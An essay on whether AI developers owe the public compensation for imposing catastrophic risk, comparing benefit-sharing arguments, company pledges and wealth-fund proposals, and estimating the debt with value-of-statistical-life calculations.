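Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) make the argument from risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which considers how to govern AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds such a system, she shares the danger with everyone else, so they argue that fairness requires that she also receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging payment for people endangered by others' activities, especially when nobody could compensate them fully after the harm, perhaps because they would be dead or the culprit would have no money.

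Bostrom and colleagues argue that anyone who gives fairness some weight should want a share for everyone the project endangers, though they don't defend a particular theory of fairness. This includes at least every human alive when the dangerous period arrives, and they also mention anyone else who could suffer from it. Wealth makes no difference, so even a rich banker in Zurich has a claim.

The share they propose does not quite fit their principle. The principle matters most when nobody can pay the victims afterwards, yet the girl would receive her share only if AI went well. A promised share could still compensate her in advance, as a lottery ticket has value before the draw, but only if she had an actual claim to it. The existing pledges give her nothing she could enforce or sell.

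It is also unclear what each person's share should be based on. If every life counts the same, everyone should receive the same amount. But if shares should reflect the years of life a person could lose, a child with seventy years ahead of her has seven times the claim of a man with ten.

### Knowledge, discovery and need

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend the broader claim that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. None of their five main arguments depends on the technology being dangerous. They mention imposed risk near the end, among further arguments they had no space to develop. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company, unlike Anthropic, has not pledged shares.

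One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments is that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. AI developers draw on ideas built up over centuries, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and on the work of people alive today, such as teachers, rare-earth miners and the taxpayers who fund universities. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) apply this argument to training data, and suggest that sharing AI profits would compensate the human labour and creativity behind it. A single contribution is usually worth very little. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of brain recordings, where one person's data could not support an AI system but pooled data from tens of thousands of people could make a valuable one.

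Nozick argued that people who merely happen to benefit from what others provide do not have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This is a good reply, but it does not give everyone a claim to a share. They ask whether fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands have really contributed to AI, and answer that nobody can trace the contributions in detail, so the best practical course is to pay everyone. That conclusion seems hasty, because we can know that a novelist contributed more than a baby to a model trained on her books, even if we can't say exactly how much.

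The claim to a share of a discovery is different because it doesn't depend on having been put at risk, as their account of two inventions illustrates. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Women who died because they had no access to forceps had reason to complain about the Chamberlens, although the forceps had never endangered them.

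Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. René Cassin, one of its drafters, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. The same article protects inventors' interests, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but not that they may keep all the benefits. Relatedly, Thomas Paine held in 1797 that the uncultivated earth is everyone's common property. On that view, a company that uses up natural resources owes everyone a return on them, and the simplest way to pay it is in equal shares. Co-owners usually also have a say over what they own, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat that right as a separate question.

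Fewer people would qualify for a share based on need. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day, and a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if governments fail to meet people's basic needs, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, including the owners of a powerful technology. But they acknowledge that a claim based on human rights ends once people have what they need. Their arguments from generosity and from the unfairness of being born in a poor country support sharing beyond that point, although these too are strongest for the poor.

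Basing payments on need also changes who has to pay. An AI company could fairly ask why it should help people in need when oil companies and governments do nothing, but it could not fairly ask that of people it had put in danger.

### Four ways to divide $120

Suppose a fund has $120 to divide among a schoolgirl, a farmer and a novelist. The girl can expect to live another 60 years, the farmer 40 and the novelist 20. The girl needs $30 to reach a decent standard of living and the farmer needs $50, while the novelist is already comfortable. An AI company has trained its model on the novelist's books, but on nothing the other two produced.

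| Ground for payment | Girl | Farmer | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, by years of life at stake | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Data supplied | $0 | $0 | $120 |
| Common ownership of the discovery | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Need | $30 | $50 | $0 |

Meeting everyone's needs takes only $80, so $40 is left over. Dividing the money by data is harsher than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept, because they think even a small or indirect contribution deserves something. But the novelist, who needs the money least, would still get the most.

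If the fund valued lives equally instead of counting years, each person would receive $40 for bearing the risk, the same as for common ownership. The two grounds would still lead to different results in other cases, because one depends on whether a company endangered people and the other on whether it made a discovery. A company that endangered everyone and discovered nothing, for example, would owe people for the risk but have no discovery to share.

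### Proposals for sharing between countries

Most proposals for international benefit-sharing are justified by need or diplomacy. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues identify three motives. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries and soften the effects of automation. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Governments of the leading AI countries may also hope to gain allies and customers. None of the three is to compensate people for the danger they are in.

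The governments' motive can produce arrangements that look odd as repayment. Dennis and colleagues discuss giving countries access to AI's benefits on condition that they follow safety rules. This is sensible diplomacy and might make a catastrophe less likely, but a debtor usually can't refuse to pay until the creditor changes his behaviour. Dennis and colleagues also suggest expanding the loans that help poorer countries buy American AI. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million in such financing between January 2020 and September 2023. These loans promote trade, and the buyers have to repay the bank.

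Other proposals would pool money for poorer countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds, run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also called for a global fund for AI. Such funds are a reasonable way to address need, but they would not pay people at risk in richer countries, and people in poor villages would gain from a new data centre only if its services reached them.

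*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) warns against treating a leading AI firm's profits as belonging only to the country where it is headquartered, since workers, data suppliers and public researchers in many countries may have helped create them. The risk also extends beyond that country. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a plan that pays only Americans, such as Musk's gift of shares to children or OpenAI's proposal for federal stakes in AI companies, would leave out about 96 per cent of the people in danger.

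### Whom the pledges would reach

The companies describe humanity as the beneficiary in their missions but choose narrower groups when they spend money. In September 2025, Taylor repeated that OpenAI's mission was to ensure AGI benefits "all of humanity", and in the same statement announced $50 million in grants for nonprofits and community organisations working on AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity. Under the old profit cap, the nonprofit would also have decided where to send the excess profits.

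Anthropic has been more explicit about the danger. According to Sultan and Shah, it devoted roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, and it has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet the direct payments it has suggested for its fund would go only to "specific populations". It has not said it will pay everyone, though it may still decide to.

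The table compares the groups that would bear a catastrophic risk with what each pledge might give them.

| Who bears the risk | Windfall clause | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund and donation match | Anthropic founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | Equal shares, but only if firms sign and choose a Windfall Trust | No direct payment; possible gains from medical research and AI resilience | No promise of payment; possible gains from safety research | No general commitment |
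| Children | The same share as adults under a trust | Research on AI and children's mental health | No specific promise | Some American children, if a founder gives to Trump Accounts |
| People without access to AI | A share under a trust, or help from development projects | New treatments, if they can get them | Help only if the fund or an employee's chosen charity provides it | Help only if a founder chooses it |
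| People born later | No reserved share | Possible gains from medical research and AI resilience | Possible gains from safety research | No specific promise |
| Animals | No specific provision | No specific provision | Help if employees choose animal charities | Help only if a founder chooses it |

Only the Windfall Trust would pay people simply for being alive, and no AI company has announced that it will pay into such a trust. Every other entry for people alive today depends on someone choosing them or on the success of a project that might help them.

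The entries for later generations are the least certain. A person born twenty years from now could live in a world that AI had permanently damaged, without having had any chance to object or claim a share. People who would never exist because a catastrophe had ended humanity are a separate and harder problem. A pledge could probably help later generations most by funding safety research, which could prevent the damage. That research could also protect every other group in the table, but a company already has a duty to make its own products safer, and doing so does not repay people for the risk it has already imposed on them.

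Animals could also die in a catastrophe that killed humans, and they cannot receive money, although people can spend it on their behalf. Bostrom and colleagues think a very rich civilisation should help animals, including wild ones, but they present this as generosity that becomes easy when resources are plentiful, rather than as compensation. A charity seeking that help could therefore only ask for it, whereas it could complain if compensation went unpaid.

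### Whether cures and growth reach everyone

A defender of AI companies might reply that this table counts the wrong kind of payment. If AI cures diseases and makes the world much richer, everyone will gain, and nobody needs to send the girl in Azerbaijan a cheque. Whether this reply works depends on whether the gains would actually reach the people who lose and compensate them, or would only be large enough to do so.

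Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The Kaldor-Hicks test is easier to pass because it requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation.

Suppose building AI exposes a shareholder, a patient and a herder to a risk that is as bad for each of them as losing $10, though the true figure could be far higher. AI then earns the shareholder $100 and gives the patient a cure worth $30 to him, but the herder gets nothing.

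| Person | Gain from AI | Cost of the risk | Result without payment | Result if the shareholder pays the herder $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | $100 | $10 | +$90 | +$75 |
| Patient | $30 | $10 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Herder | $0 | $10 | −$10 | +$5 |
| Total | $130 | $30 | +$100 | +$100 |

The project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the herder never receives anything, because the shareholder could pay him $10 and keep $80. It is a Pareto improvement only if he actually receives at least $10. The total is $100 whether or not he is paid, so we cannot tell from a forecast of how much AI will add to the world economy whether anyone has compensated the herder.

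If the cure reached the herder's village and was worth $12 to him, he would finish $2 ahead without a cheque from the shareholder. The claim that AI's benefits will reach everyone is therefore a prediction, and it could be right. Software spreads more easily than most technologies. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, and that anyone with a connection could use some advanced systems for free. Volvo's seat belt spread quickly around the world because Volvo gave the design away.

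There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. Two billion people have no internet access. ChatGPT's paid version cost $20 a month in every country when Dennis and colleagues wrote, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that if markets or national security govern AI-driven science, its value will concentrate in a few rich companies and technologically dominant states. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research in richer ones, but have usually not received a fair return in products such as those used in pandemics. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that what benefits the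 public in one country will not necessarily do so in another.

Rapid growth would make it much cheaper to compensate everyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. They argue that in such a rich world, it matters most that the winners give something. Growth would give the winners the means to pay, but they could still refuse.

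A better version of the companies' reply starts from a warning that Bostrom and colleagues attach to their own principle, that firms which must pay for the harms they spread but get no credit for the benefits may face worse incentives than if neither were counted. It would therefore be unfair to ignore a cure that a company gives away. But the credit should apply only to the person who receives the cure, because in the example the patient's cure doesn't help the herder.

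Companies will sell many of these benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary markets could satisfy the claims they defend, as long as high prices do not exclude too many people. This makes sense when the claims are based on need, because a farmer who can comfortably afford a cure does not need to be given it. Selling benefits works less well as a way to repay a debt. If the hiker sold the cabin's owner a new chair at the usual price, she would still owe him for the one she burned, even if he was delighted with the new one.

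## Payments for lost jobs and payments for catastrophic risk

AI companies mostly cite jobs as their reason for sharing their gains, as the windfall clause's proponents did. They seldom offer money for catastrophic risk itself, although they often mention it alongside jobs. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, quoted at length in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, lists economic disruption, misuse and "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems" in a single sentence. A reader could easily take the dividend proposed in the same paper as a response to all three.

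### Lost wages and lost lives

Suppose a translator loses her clients to a chatbot. Money can replace most of what she has lost, because a cheque pays the rent as well as her fees did, but it can't replace the work itself. Anthropic concedes this in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls financial support necessary but not sufficient. If AI killed her, no sum would help. If it permanently disempowered humanity, she might still have money, but nobody could ensure that the money would keep buying what she needed.

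Job losses are also easier to forecast and count. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that more than 9 per cent of American workers, around 15 million people, could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition to AI, according to The Next Web's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026). Sam Altman thinks a jobs apocalypse is unlikely, and unemployment figures will eventually show who was right. Nobody will learn the true chance of a catastrophe this way, because a year without one is likely whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

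If 9 workers in 100 lose their jobs, the other 91 can support them, which is how unemployment insurance works. A catastrophe would hit nearly everyone at once, leaving few people to support the rest. The risk also falls on people who have no job to lose, such as babies and pensioners. They bear it now, whereas a translator's loss starts when her clients leave.

Losing work to AI probably gives someone a weaker claim against an AI company than being exposed to catastrophic risk does. A supermarket that opens next to a small grocer may ruin him without owing him anything, since he had no right to his customers. But he would have a complaint if it stored fireworks against his wall, even if they never went off. A translator who loses work to AI is mostly in the position of the grocer who loses his customers, though she has a better case if the company trained its model on her translations. Governments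 usually support people like her because they need help, not because a competitor has wronged them. AI companies have been most willing to discuss paying for lost jobs, though they probably owe less for those than for imposing catastrophic risk.

### What is on offer

Several proposals to give the public stock in AI companies differ greatly in size. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI did not say in its April paper who would finance its Public Wealth Fund, whose returns could go to citizens. Gardels reports that Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation should hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. A company worth $1 trillion would give up $25 billion in shares in the first year, and a fund that never sold its shares would own about a fifth of the company after ten years.

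OpenAI has committed itself to much less. On the page for its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The money it offers there is for researchers who develop them, in grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Its discussions about giving the federal government a 5 per cent stake were at a very preliminary stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

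A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would create an AI sovereign wealth fund and impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian survey of the American proposals. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Critics object that seizing half of a company would frighten off investors and drive AI development abroad. The Next Web expects the bill to fail in this Congress.

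Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund is mostly for studying AI's effects on workers, though IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) describes it as money for "studying and addressing" them. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that grants will mostly be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for about 7 to 40 projects. Only universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply. Some displaced workers may receive an income or a guaranteed job as participants in a trial, but the fund is not meant to support displaced workers in general. Divided among Briggs's 15 million workers, it would come to about $13 each.

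Anthropic has also promised $150 million for a fellowship programme called the Claude Corps. Fortune (2026) reports that the programme pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free Claude credits.

Anthropic looks to the government for larger payments. Its June policy framework recommends measures that depend on the level of unemployment. At around 5 per cent, it would widen access to government-backed savings accounts, which can now hold only index funds, and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. At unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income or public ownership of shares. Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative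 AI* (2026) warns that a basic income is expensive and could reduce productivity and the supply of labour, but accepts that some form of it may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work.

Other politicians have proposed narrower taxes. Infostart reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy and water that data centres use, to make up for environmental damage. Senator Mark Kelly would tax digital advertising, the use of data and AI companies' excess profits. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). In November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told two ministries to study a fund like the one Sanders proposed (News, *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens*, 2026). Malaysia already requires contributions from foreign AI investors. Google, for example, must put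 about $146 million into water infrastructure and train 1,000 young Malaysians.

### Two tests

To see what a payment is for, it helps to ask whether the payer would still owe it if nobody lost a job, and whether the payer would still owe it if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. Compensation for lost work should depend only on the job losses, and compensation for catastrophic risk only on the risk. If the payer would owe the money in both cases, the payment rests on some other ground, or on several grounds at once.

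Few of the sponsors accept that they owe anything, so the table applies the tests to the reasons they give.

| Scheme | Sponsor and stage | Size | Does the reason hold if nobody loses a job? | Does the reason hold if there is no catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund | OpenAI, discussion paper | Not set | Yes | Yes |
| Federal stakes in AI companies | OpenAI, early talks | 5% of each company | Yes | Yes |
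| AI sovereign wealth fund | Sanders, bill in the Senate | 50% of the largest companies, about $7 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic, open to applications | $200 million | No | Yes |
| Basic income paid for by new taxes | Amodei, suggestion | Not set | No | Yes |

None of the schemes gets the result that a payment for catastrophic risk should. OpenAI justifies its fund by saying that everyone should share in the growth, which would be just as good a reason if AI were perfectly safe and created as many jobs as it destroyed. Sanders names jobs, privacy and mental health among the things AI threatens, but he justifies taking the shares by saying that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That claim doesn't depend on any harm, though it fits oddly with a dividend that would go only to Americans. Warren's tax also gets two yeses, because it pays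 for a third harm. Kelly's taxes would get the same result as Amodei's if the revenue went to displaced workers.

Anthropic's public benefit fund is harder to classify. Helping workers is only one of its possible uses, so it could still serve at least part of its purpose if nobody lost a job. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) does not indicate that the fund's size would depend on how dangerous AI is.

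The tests have a weakness, because a fund that owed $10 for lost wages and $5 for risk would also get two yeses. Removing either debt would leave the other. Asking whether the sum would shrink if a debt were removed would show whether the sum includes that debt. If the catastrophic risk fell to zero, Sanders would presumably still want 50 per cent and OpenAI would still be discussing 5 per cent, so neither figure seems to include anything for the risk.

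The companies have policies on catastrophe, but they propose to prevent it rather than pay for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), OpenAI's April paper includes plans for containing rogue AI. Anthropic published its economic framework alongside another that would let governments block dangerous deployments. An additional dollar is better spent on prevention than on compensation, but prevention does not repay people for the risk imposed on them.

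### One fund, two debts

The label on a payment matters because the same dollars can't settle two debts. A company could point out that money from one fund can go to several causes, and a man can likewise pay his rent and his child support from one bank account. But he can't count the $500 he gives his landlord toward child support.

Both points are correct, and an example shows how they fit together. Suppose a translator has lost $30,000 in wages to AI, a nurse has kept her job, and the company owes each woman $5,000 for the risk she has borne. The fund has exactly the $40,000 needed to pay these debts. If it pays an equal dividend, each woman gets $20,000, which is $15,000 too much for the nurse and $15,000 too little for the translator. If it pays only for lost wages, the translator gets $30,000 and the fund still owes each woman $5,000. It can settle all the debts by paying the translator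 $35,000 and the nurse $5,000, but only if somebody has worked out how much is owed for wages and how much for risk.

The nurse has borne the risk without losing any wages, so bearing risk and losing wages are separate losses. Counting two debts would be unfair if both were for the same loss. For example, a passenger who can sue both the bus company and the driver over a broken leg can't collect the cost of the leg twice.

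Whether a payment is labelled as compensation for lost jobs or for catastrophic risk also determines when it stops. Anthropic's framework ties support to unemployment, so if unemployment stayed at 4 per cent while models became far more dangerous, the translator and the nurse would face greater risk without gaining a stronger claim to support. A payment that doesn't cover lost wages also leaves nothing to compensate for the risk. Sanders's $1,000 would leave the translator $29,000 short in the first year, and it would be strange to tell her that it had also compensated her for the danger.

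### Whether the money lowers resistance

Payments for lost jobs might make people more willing to tolerate the risk. This effect is clearest for governments. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. That would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, while it also decides whether to hold back a dangerous model.

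Tom's Hardware reports that news of OpenAI's 5 per cent offer came six days after the company delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Some investors told Axios that the idea looked like a PR stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, long before the delay, so the timing is weaker evidence of these motives than it looks.

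There is less evidence about the public. Verasight, a polling firm, found in June that 69 per cent of Americans would support forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, but support for forcing companies to do this doesn't show whether people would accept more danger in return. In another June poll, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 39.9 per cent chose taxing AI companies and paying everyone a dividend, the most popular policy, and 17.7 per cent chose banning AI. Respondents could choose more than one policy, so the two groups may overlap.

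Opposition to data centres has risen while the offers have multiplied. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 61 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in the spring, although their expectations of AI had hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that promises of money calm people, because hardly anyone has received a payment, many may not have heard of the proposals, and people may oppose data centres for other reasons, such as higher electricity bills. Opposition might have risen faster without the offers.

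The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* asked more than 3,200 adults to name the price of their support for data centres, and ran a randomised experiment on which kinds of company investment people would prefer. Even a clear price for accepting a nearby data centre would tell us little about how much money people would want in return for accepting a chance of extinction. Some people may not want to be paid at all. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, found that most groups preferred a cash payment from a tax on AI profits, but the youngest leaned towards public ownership and spending on retraining and AI safety.

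Ownership might also increase resistance if it came with votes. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, and he says Americans must be able to slow AI down. OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, as Gardels quotes it, promises citizens returns but doesn't mention votes. But the commission would have its own conflict of interest, because halting a dangerous model could cut every American's dividend.

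## How large the debt would be

No AI company has published a figure for what it would owe the public for imposing a catastrophic risk. Regulators put a monetary value on much smaller risks of death to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Their method gives a rough first estimate for AI, but it becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

### What a small risk costs

The value of a statistical life is the total that a large group would pay for small cuts in their own risks of dying that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, although nobody in the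 group has agreed to die for that sum.

American agencies now use higher figures. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. Regulators don't always use such numbers. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, and its head told Congress in May that it was developing a better method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

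People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so estimates of the value of a statistical life are much lower there. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated averages of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income countries, and $6.4 million for high-income countries. If AI companies paid by these values, a person bearing a 1 per cent risk of death would receive $1,070 in a low-income country and $64,000 in a high-income country.

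Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, transferability and global application* (2026) recommends against assigning lower values to lives in poorer countries in decisions that cross borders, because this would build global inequality into safety decisions. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), the philosopher John Broome notes that American agencies already value rich and poor Americans' lives equally, but that the EPA does not extend this to the rest of the world. A single worldwide value of $1 million treats everyone alike. It is also cautious, because it is less than a tenth of the American figure and probably below the population-weighted average of Viscusi and Masterman's four groups.

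### From a chance to a sum

The expected loss is the product of the chance of the catastrophe, the number of people it would kill, and the value of a statistical life. The table assumes the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Debt per person at $1 million a life | Total debt at $1 million a life | Total debt at $14.1 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
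| 0.1% | 8.2 million | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | $116 trillion |
| 1% | 82 million | $10,000 | $82 trillion | $1,156 trillion |
| 10% | 820 million | $100,000 | $820 trillion | $11,562 trillion |

Even with the cautious value, the debt for imposing a 1 per cent risk is about two thirds of annual world output. A firm paying $488 billion a year under the windfall clause would need 168 years to pay it off.

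The same formula gives the largest risk that the present pledges would cover. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings of $167 billion and Anthropic's $70 billion fund total $237 billion, or $29 for each person alive. Dividing the total by $8,200 trillion, the value of all 8.2 billion lives at $1 million each, gives a chance of about 0.003 per cent, or 1 in 35,000. At $14.1 million a life, the pledges would cover a chance of about 1 in 490,000. Counting Anthropic's donation match, its founders' pledge and OpenAI's latest valuation would still leave the 0.003 per cent figure below 0.01 per cent. These calculations favour the companies by assuming that all the money would go towards repaying people for the risk.

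Few people who take the danger seriously think the chance is that low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a baseline of 1 per cent. Valuing a life at $10 million, he calculates that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, more than the country's annual output per person.

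Jones's comparison with Covid-19 suggests that such sums are not absurd. Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of their output by limiting economic activity during a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. That is about $3,400 per person, or roughly $1.1 million for each death expected at that rate. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, and spending it could not have prevented every death.

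Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, not how much the companies owe. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year, but in about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending barely reduced it. A debt for imposing the risk would remain even if nothing could make the systems safer, because people would still bear the danger.

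### Where the method breaks down

At a 10 per cent chance, the debt is $820 trillion, more than all the private wealth in the world, which is commonly estimated at roughly $500 trillion. This doesn't prove that the companies owe less, since an arsonist who burns down a city can owe more than he has. But nobody could pay the debt, so it can't serve as a price for imposing the risk.

The formula also assumes that a risk 100 times as large requires 100 times as much compensation. The EPA says its rules typically cut risks by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and it doesn't claim that people value larger risks at the same rate. Its figures also measure what people would pay to reduce a risk, whereas an AI company would owe the least people would accept to bear one. The two amounts are nearly equal for tiny risks but diverge as the risk grows.

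Suppose a woman has $1 million to live on for the rest of her life, and she scores that life at 90, on a scale where death is 0 and a life of unlimited wealth is 100. Doubling her money would raise the score to 95, and in general her score is 100 minus 10 times the ratio of $1 million to her wealth. If she cares only about her average score and her chance of death is p, she would pay at most 9p / (1 + 9p) million dollars to remove the risk and would accept no less than 9p / (1 − 10p) million dollars to bear it.

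| Chance of death | Regulators' method | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9,000 | $8,900 | $9,100 |
| 1% | $90,000 | $83,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $450,000 | $310,000 | $900,000 |
| 10% | $900,000 | $474,000 | No sum is enough |

The regulators' price is only slightly too low for a 1 per cent risk, but it is meaningless for a 10 per cent risk, because even unlimited wealth would leave her with an average score of 90. The risk at which no amount of money is enough depends on the invented scores, and it would be lower for people who care less about money. If real people resemble her, $82 trillion is a reasonable order of magnitude for a 1 per cent risk, but $820 trillion is far too low for a 10 per cent risk.

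Adding up individual deaths also leaves out part of what extinction would destroy. Each person's price mainly covers her own risk, but the EPA notes that people often pay more to reduce a risk when doing so also protects others, and a parent might give much more to save her children than to save herself. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones supposes that society cares about one future generation, the same size as the present population but with twice as much life ahead per person. This would triple the value at stake, from $82 trillion to $246 trillion, although it is not obvious that anyone alive could claim the extra.

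A company could try to subtract from its debt the gains it expects AI to bring. Economists disagree about how much risk those gains could justify. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28 per cent, even assuming it would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. Both results concern whether AI is worth the risk for people on average, not for any particular person.

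In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), Broome made the more basic objection that no finite sum could compensate someone for an immediate death, because money is useless to the dead. Economists had avoided this difficulty by pricing the risk of death instead, which Broome thought took unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a sealed box contains the names of the people a project will kill. If the government keeps the box shut, everyone will accept a modest payment for a small risk, including the people named inside, who would refuse any offer if they knew.

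An AI catastrophe differs from Broome's case because it might kill everyone or nobody, so there is no list of victims to conceal. But his argument still applies after the fact. If the catastrophe happens, the $10,000 will not have compensated anyone for her death, and if it doesn't, nobody will have died. The payment makes sense only if exposure to the danger is itself a loss. Britain's safety regulator, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes, likewise warns against confusing the value it places on preventing a fatality with the compensation appropriate to the loss of a life.

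Broome compared money to roses: no number of roses could make up for a major loss, but this shows only that roses are a poor measure. He did not conclude that life is infinitely valuable or that governments must reject every project that kills someone. On his view, a deadly project may still be an improvement, even though compensation can't establish that it is. An AI company could therefore be right to build AI even if it can't pay what it owes.

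### Risk compared with what

The calculation so far does not specify which risk a company has to pay for. In the earlier invented example, the careful firm's entry cuts the total risk from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, and 2 of those 7 points come from its own systems. The firm's debt depends on what one compares its conduct with.

| Comparison | Effect on the risk | Debt at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|
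| Nobody builds powerful AI | The firm's systems add 2 points | $164 trillion |
| Rivals build and the firm stays out | The firm's entry removes 3 points | Nothing |
| The same, but its entry makes rivals hurry and adds 4 points to their share | The firm's entry adds 1 point | $82 trillion |

A firm that accepts the racing argument will choose the second comparison. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones summed up each laboratory's reasoning as "maybe I'm safer than the other people". By the usual standard of compensation, a firm that lowers everyone's risk owes nothing, because it leaves nobody worse off.

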